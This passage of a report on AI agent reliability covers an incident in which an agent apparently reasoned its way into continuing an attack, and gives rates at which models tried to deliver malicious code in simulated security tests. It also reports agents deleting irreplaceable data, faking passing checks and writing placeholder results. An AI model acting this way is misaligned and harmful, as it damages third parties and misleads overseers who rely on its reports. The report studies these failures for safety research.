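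But these explanations come after the fact. A theory that describes the Assistant by its values would have predicted that an agent which recognises harm to a real person will usually stop. To explain why agents behave differently, the theory needs a second character, or a hypocritical one, and it still doesn't explain why the errors all go in the same direction.

The reward account explains the lean directly, because concluding that the maintainer was simulated let the task continue, while the opposite conclusion would have ended the attack. It can also explain the gap, if training scored long tasks by their outcome and direct questions by how sensible the answers were. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that training may have favoured reasoning towards whatever conclusion helps complete the task. This is a hypothesis, and they describe their evidence for it as fairly indirect because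 they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

The milder form of the reward account seems to explain this incident better. Mythos 5's behaviour looks like a habit of reaching convenient conclusions, and nothing in the experiments shows that it was aiming for a score.

To test whether the behaviour was limited to one run, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, each starting with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it didn't.

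| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

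GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops because of obstacles might attack when there are fewer. The newer Claude models' low rates are also hard to interpret, because their outputs raised the possibility of a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's outputs described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its rate may not carry over to real systems.

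### Predictions that would separate the accounts

Both accounts can absorb a single incident, so experiments that change one thing at a time are more useful.

| What researchers vary | Character account predicts | Reward account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the training prompt permits a bad act | Permission stops the act from spreading to other situations | The act becomes common wherever it scores well, with or without permission |
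| How training text describes AI assistants, with rewards unchanged | Conduct moves towards the description | Little change on tasks scored by outcome |
| Whether the agent is doing a task or answering questions about it | Similar values in both | Different conduct if training scored the two differently |
| Which conclusion would let the task continue | Mistakes fall on both sides, as an honest person's would | Mistakes favour that conclusion |

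Inoculation prompting and the Pangolin experiment support the character account. A 2026 study by Tice and colleagues also supports it. Adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of malign AI made it behave worse. The AISI experiments support the reward account on the other two predictions.

The two sets of evidence come from different kinds of training. The experiments on insecure code and Pangolin trained models on fixed texts, with no outcome to score. Mythos 5 was carrying out the kind of long task that developers usually train models to do with outcome rewards. Character may therefore explain more of how an agent talks, and reward more of how it pursues a difficult task. Researchers could check this by giving one base model varying amounts of both kinds of training, then again comparing what it does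 with what it says when asked.

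## Checks, retries and other ways of generating text

A check outside the model may catch an agent's mistake, whatever caused it. A verifier, such as a test suite or a proof checker, accepts or rejects what the model generated. If it rejects an attempt, the harness can discard it and have the model generate another. Some researchers want to change the generating step itself, so that a model doesn't have to finalize its output one token at a time.

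### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability q, the attempts are independent, and the verifier never makes a mistake. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so:

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If an agent has a q = 0.3 chance of success on each try and gets k = 10 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. An agent that usually fails therefore becomes quite reliable if a perfect check can identify a successful try.

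Attempts by the same model at the same task are rarely independent, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time on half its tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 30%, and retries can't raise it above 50%.

| Attempts | 30% chance on every task | 60% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
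| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

Real agents' results fall somewhere between the columns. In Bjarnason and colleagues' coding tests, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the problems per attempt, and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. If the attempts had been independent and every problem had the same chance of being solved, the second figure would have been 88%.

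Verifiers also make mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt but also 10% of the wrong ones. With q = 0.3, an attempt is correct and accepted 30% of the time, and wrong and accepted 7% of the time. The final answer is therefore right at most 30/37 of the time, or 81%, however many attempts the agent gets. On a harder task with q = 0.01, the limit is 9%, because almost every attempt is wrong. Retrying on hard tasks therefore requires a verifier that accepts a much smaller share of wrong attempts.

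A retry also needs a clean start. A harness can restore a project's files from a copy, but it can't unsend an email.

### Voting on each step

Checking every step usually works better than checking only the finished run. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task 35% of the time. With three full runs and a perfect check at the end of each, it succeeds 72% of the time. If it instead gets up to three tries at each step, with a perfect check after each try, it succeeds 99% of the time and takes no more steps than three full runs.

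When a step has no verifier, developers can run it several times and take a vote. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, the accuracy of reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution had fallen sharply beyond five or six disks.

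The system, called MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't do long reasoning before it answers:

1. Each call gives the model the strategy, the current arrangement of disks and the previous move. The model returns one move and the new arrangement.
2. The software discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since such responses contain more errors.
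3. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new arrangement to the next call.

MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. To see why three votes were enough, suppose the right answer has probability p and a single wrong answer has the rest. The right answer is the first to get k votes ahead with probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

A model that errs once in 1,000 steps, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for short responses, has essentially no chance of finishing the puzzle without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a three-vote lead raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. Each call also gives the model only the current arrangement, so it has no record of old mistakes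 to continue.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, and the steps are known in advance and about equally easy. The researchers also acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle. The result is good evidence that a small error rate per step doesn't set a fixed limit on how long a task can be, but it doesn't show that an agent could divide up a job that nobody has done before.

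Voting lowers accuracy when the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. If the right answer has a 40% chance on each vote, it is the first to lead by three votes 23% of the time and the first to lead by ten votes only 2% of the time. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps where a wrong answer was more likely in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces on a line must swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most steps, but in the larger puzzles it got a few of them wrong more than half the time.

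Pushkin and Abbé's remedy starts with several independent votes on each move. If the votes disagree, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and the software counts which move these sequences contain at the disputed step. Looking ahead helps because a bad move may lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later. With 12 pieces on each side, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 0% of runs with one try per step, 16% with voting alone and 56% with voting and look-ahead. The method still accepts a wrong move if all the first votes agree on it. They also found that different models struggled with different steps, so mixing models might make the votes less correlated.

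### A proof of 17 million lines

A proof checker comes closest to the perfect verifier in the formula. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

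This proof took months of repeated work under expert guidance, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. A checker can also reject a faulty step however the model came to write it. Claude therefore need not be accurate enough to write the whole proof in one unchecked pass. If any wrong line would ruin the proof, an even chance of getting all 17 million lines right that way would require an error rate of about 4 in 100 million lines (ln(2) / 17,000,000).

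Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a set of checks run at the University of Waterloo. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the verdicts came from ordinary proof-checking software:

- All 175,187 files compiled.
- The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no unproved assumption had slipped in.
- Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each inference, accepted every file.
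- A second kernel, which other programmers had written independently, accepted everything the theorems depend on. This guards against a bug in Lean itself.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because a kernel would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Torres notes that eight days before this proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had included this question in a list of four to ask about any such proof.

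Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines on November 25. It proves the same theorems, and six kernels accepted it. A model that made about 9 errors per million lines would have an even chance of writing this version correctly in one pass. That error rate is over 200 times what the earlier version would allow, so the length of a proof is a poor measure of how hard it was to find.

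The checks establish that the theorem is true but don't explain why. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove. The proof is strong evidence that a model and a checker together can produce a very long text without a fatal error. It provides little evidence of how accurate a model's text is when nothing checks it.

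### Training a verifier

Few tasks come with a proof checker, so developers often ask another model to judge the work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on real runs of software, terminal and biology agents. People marked the first mistake in each failed run, and six leading models then tried to find it.

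The best of the six found the exact step in 26.8% of the failed software runs and 32.3% of the failed terminal runs. The six were often close. GPT-5.5, for example, found the exact step in 21.9% of the software runs and came within three steps in 48.7%.

The judges did better when they only had to decide whether a run had failed, but they tended to make opposite errors. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the failures. By the retry arithmetic, missed failures are much worse than false alarms for an agent that keeps trying until a judge accepts its work.

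Rahman and colleagues then trained a small verifier called Scout, with 4 billion parameters, on the human labels. Most steps in a run are correct, so a verifier could score well by approving every step. To prevent this, they made the main part of the reward for a failed run the share of correct steps that Scout recognised multiplied by the share of wrong steps it caught, which was zero if Scout approved everything.

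They used Scout to pick the most promising of several finished runs, about five per task on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench.

| How the final run was obtained | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| One run by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| One run by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among several runs | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout chose among several runs | 90.2% | 78.0% |

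Scout chose better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is impressive for such a small model, but the gains are modest in absolute terms. Its choices beat the best single agent by 1.2 points on SWE-bench and beat Claude Opus 4.6 by seven or eight of the 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench. If five independent runs each had an 81.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed on almost every task, so either the runs tended to fail on the same tasks or Scout failed to choose some successful ones.

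Choosing among finished runs also comes too late to prevent damage. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could instead flag the first mistake while the agent is still working, so the agent could backtrack before building on it.

### Work that is hard to check

Easy, reliable checks exist mainly for work that a program can run or compare with a known answer, such as code with good tests, formal proofs and calculations. Feedback from the environment seems to matter a lot. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

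Even a good test covers only what its author thought of. When one agent ran out of disk space, it deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment and still passed its test. Researchers found 65 unsafe actions across the runs, three quarters of them irreversible.

Open-ended research is harder to check because a false finding can look the same as a true one. Agents sometimes wrote placeholder results or faked a passing check, mostly on science-style tasks where no automatic check could expose them. Business strategies and long-range forecasts are hard to check for another reason, which is that their outcomes may not be known for years. Human experts can review such work in the meantime, but expert review is slow and expensive, and experts may disagree.

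### Self-correction without outside feedback

The simplest verifier would be the model itself. Rereading an answer gives the model more computation, though no new information about the world, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 usually recognised its own false claims when given them separately.

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. They pointed out that researchers reporting earlier successes had sometimes used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which a real user couldn't do.

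Training can make a model's second attempt at a problem better than its first, rather than worse. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 1.5 Flash on pairs of attempts, with no outside feedback between the two. Before training, the model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell by 11.2 percentage points from the first attempt to the second. After training, it rose by 4.4 points.

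Agents have a harder job because they must notice a mistake somewhere in a long run without being asked to look. When nothing was visibly broken, the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied caught their first mistake in about one run in seven. In software work, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. Some of that increase must come from hard tasks, where mistakes cluster anyway, but it is also consistent with agents building on errors they haven't noticed.

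*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) found similar results for Qwen3-8B on two tests of tool use. About 19% of the model's steps contained an error, and it later recovered from about 19% of those errors. These figures depend on the judgement of another model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

They then trained the model to recover:

1. The software looks for places where two runs of the same task diverge, or where one run goes in circles.
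2. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider.
3. The software restores a saved copy of the environment, and the agent continues from there with the hint.
4. Training reinforces the new actions if the run ends with a better score than the original. The hint is absent from the context during this update, so the model has to learn to recover without it.

On both tests, this did better on average than the other training methods Li and Cai tried. The old finding that models can't correct themselves therefore seems to result more from how people trained them than from a limit of writing one token at a time. But evidence from current agents suggests that outside feedback is still far more dependable than self-correction.

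### Training on several future tokens

Verifiers leave the generating loop alone. Multi-token prediction changes the training objective, so that at each position the model also predicts tokens further ahead.

In 2024 Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta trained a network to predict the next four tokens at once, with a separate set of outputs for each. A model with 13 billion parameters solved 12% more problems on one set of short programming exercises and 17% more on another than a comparable model trained to predict only the next token. The smallest models didn't benefit.

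This objective targets a weakness of teacher forcing. A model that must predict the fourth token without seeing the three before it can rely less on simple continuation, so training pushes it more towards representing where the text is going. However, models trained this way still failed on some versions of the path-star task.

The extra outputs can also act as drafts for speculative decoding. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, learned to predict one extra token, and the main model accepted that token 85 to 90% of the time, which made generation about 1.8 times faster. A model trained to predict several tokens ahead can thus still run as an ordinary autoregressive model. The programming exercises were short, so they are weak evidence about long agent runs.

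### Text diffusion

Diffusion models drop the left-to-right order. As Constantin (2026) explains in *Inception's Mercury 3*, they start with rough, noisy output and refine many tokens at once, much as image generators do. In a common version, the noise consists of blanks:

1. The software places a row of blanks after the prompt.
2. The model predicts a token for every blank in one pass, using the text on both sides.
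3. The software fills in the positions where the model is most confident and leaves the others blank.
4. The model runs again on the partly filled text, until no blanks remain.

Whether a diffusion language model can revise its earlier words depends on the version. In the basic procedure that Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Tale of Two Temperatures*, the model can write the end of a sentence before the beginning, but once it fills a blank with a token, it can't change that token. Other versions can make such changes, and Kuleshov (2026), in *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model*, includes iterative refinement and built-in error correction among the techniques behind recent open models.

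Filling several blanks in one pass can produce words that don't belong together. Suppose a model gives "New York" and "Los Angeles" a 50% chance each of filling two blanks. If the software draws the two words separately, it will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Filling only the blanks where the model's top choice has the highest probability reduces this problem, because the second word is easy to predict once the first is in place.

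Filling in the tokens the model is surest of first also makes repeated attempts more alike, so retrying helps less. The software leaves the forking tokens, where an answer could go either way, until last because the model is least sure about them. By then the surrounding text has settled the choice. In Olausson and colleagues' example, a program could use either of two libraries, but the model fills in the body of the function first, and that body fits only one of them. Adding some randomness to the order brought the share of problems solved in many attempts close to the left-to-right level in nearly all their tests.

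The clearest advantage of diffusion is speed. Google's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, generates text up to four times as fast as ordinary models, according to *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026). The model refines blocks of 256 tokens, settles about 20 tokens per pass and produces roughly 1,500 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip, according to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026).

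Google made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, using less than 10% of the number of tokens in the original training. DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time with only a small loss of quality. A model can therefore use what it learned from predicting the next token even when it generates text in a different order.

In October 2026 Inception released Mercury 3, a diffusion model more than 40 times the size of the company's first. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 generates 1,068 tokens a second. On the company's own benchmarks, Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 while running four to eight times faster. Both are their companies' fast, cheap models, Luna from OpenAI and Haiku from Anthropic, so the result doesn't show that diffusion models match the strongest autoregressive ones.

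### Diffusion models as agents

Diffusion models did poorly in early tests as agents. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared four open diffusion models with two autoregressive models of similar size. On household tasks, simulated science experiments and a navigation game, the diffusion models succeeded 2.0 to 7.5% of the time on average, compared with 31.8% and 45.0% for the autoregressive models. The diffusion models failed every multi-turn tool-calling task, though the autoregressive models also completed only 4.0% and 12.5% of them. The diffusion agents often repeated the same failed action or wrote malformed JSON.

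Lu and colleagues blame parallel generation, which they think weakens the dependence of later tokens on earlier ones. But the models also differed in other ways. For example, one of the diffusion models started from Qwen2.5, while the better autoregressive model was the newer Qwen3. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the generation method from the effect of how well developers had trained each model to act.

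In *DLLM Agent*, Zhen, Lin and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating them by training two 7-billion-parameter models on the same agent runs and using the same harness for both. They tested the models on 110 questions that require searching the Chinese web.

| | Autoregressive agent | Diffusion agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Tool calls per run | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Turns per run | 14.8 | 13.0 |
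| Runs with a malformed tool call | 1.9% | 6.4% |

The diffusion agent was more than 30% faster than the autoregressive agent, and it wrote an overall plan in 62% of runs, compared with 38%. The autoregressive agent did better on questions where each answer leads to the next, while the diffusion agent did better when it had to satisfy several conditions at once.

Those patterns make sense, but 15.5% of 110 is only 17 questions. The autoregressive agent also averaged 14.8 turns out of a maximum of 15, so many of its runs probably ended because they reached the limit. Still, equal accuracy after equal training suggests that much of the gap Lu and colleagues found came from training. Mercury 3's results also suggest this. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, tested it on 50 navigation tasks on live websites, and it completed half of them, significantly more than GPT-6.1 Sol.

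A diffusion agent still acts in sequence. In Zhen and colleagues' system, the model refines one action, the harness executes it, and both the action and its result enter the context as fixed text. If the model can revise a draft, it can correct a wrong file name before the harness executes the call, but not afterwards. The next action depends on the agent's earlier actions, including its mistakes, so a diffusion agent could in principle condition on its own errors just as an autoregressive one does.

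### Reasoning in internal states

When a model writes "130" in the middle of a calculation, it discards whatever information its vectors held about alternatives such as "140". Continuous reasoning is meant to keep that information by letting the model take intermediate steps without choosing a token.

In December 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta described a method called Coconut. At each reasoning step, the network's last vector becomes the input to the next pass, with no token in between. Because a vector can represent several possibilities at once, the model can put off choosing between them. After a set number of these steps, it goes back to writing words.

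"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" reports tests in which GPT-2 reasoned with internal vectors instead of written words. On logic puzzles that require searching through many connected facts, the model scored 97.0%, against 77.5% with a written chain of thought. On school mathematics it scored 34.1%, against 42.9% with a written chain of thought. A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, which seems to help most when a problem has many dead ends.

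In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can run the same group of layers many times before it writes each token. The number of layers therefore doesn't fix the amount of computation per token. More repetitions improved the model's scores on reasoning tests.

Both methods address real limits of written reasoning, but the models were small and the problems short. People can't read a sequence of vectors as they can a chain of thought, however imperfectly the chain reflects the computation, and this could be a serious drawback for agents in particular. Coconut still takes its steps one after another, so an error in an early vector can affect all the later ones.

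### Predicting representations instead of words

LeCun's 2022 paper, which argued that token errors compound, also proposed a replacement for next-token prediction called a joint-embedding predictive architecture. One network, the encoder, turns an observation into a vector. A second network predicts the vector of a later observation from the first vector and possibly an action. Training compares the predicted vector with the actual one, and never compares words or pixels.

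The advantage is that the system can ignore detail. A video of a windy street contains thousands of moving leaves whose exact positions nobody could predict, and the encoder can leave them out. But the encoder could also give every observation the same vector, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless, so developers have to design the training to prevent this.

The system would predict the results of different sequences of actions, choose the sequence that ends closest to its goal, carry out the first action and plan again. Looking ahead is built into this design, whereas a language model has to learn it from text. Errors still compound, since a prediction ten steps ahead depends on nine earlier predictions. Planning again after each action limits this buildup, as new tool results can for a language-model agent.

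The best-known results come from video and robotics. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could control robot arms in laboratories it had no data from, picking up objects and placing them to match a goal image. For text, Hai Huang, LeCun and Randall Balestriero added a representation-prediction loss to ordinary next-token training in September 2025. This improved several language models on tasks such as turning descriptions into code, though the models still generate their output one token at a time. Neither experiment compares LeCun's full design with a language-model agent on a long task, so the results don't show which would be more reliable.
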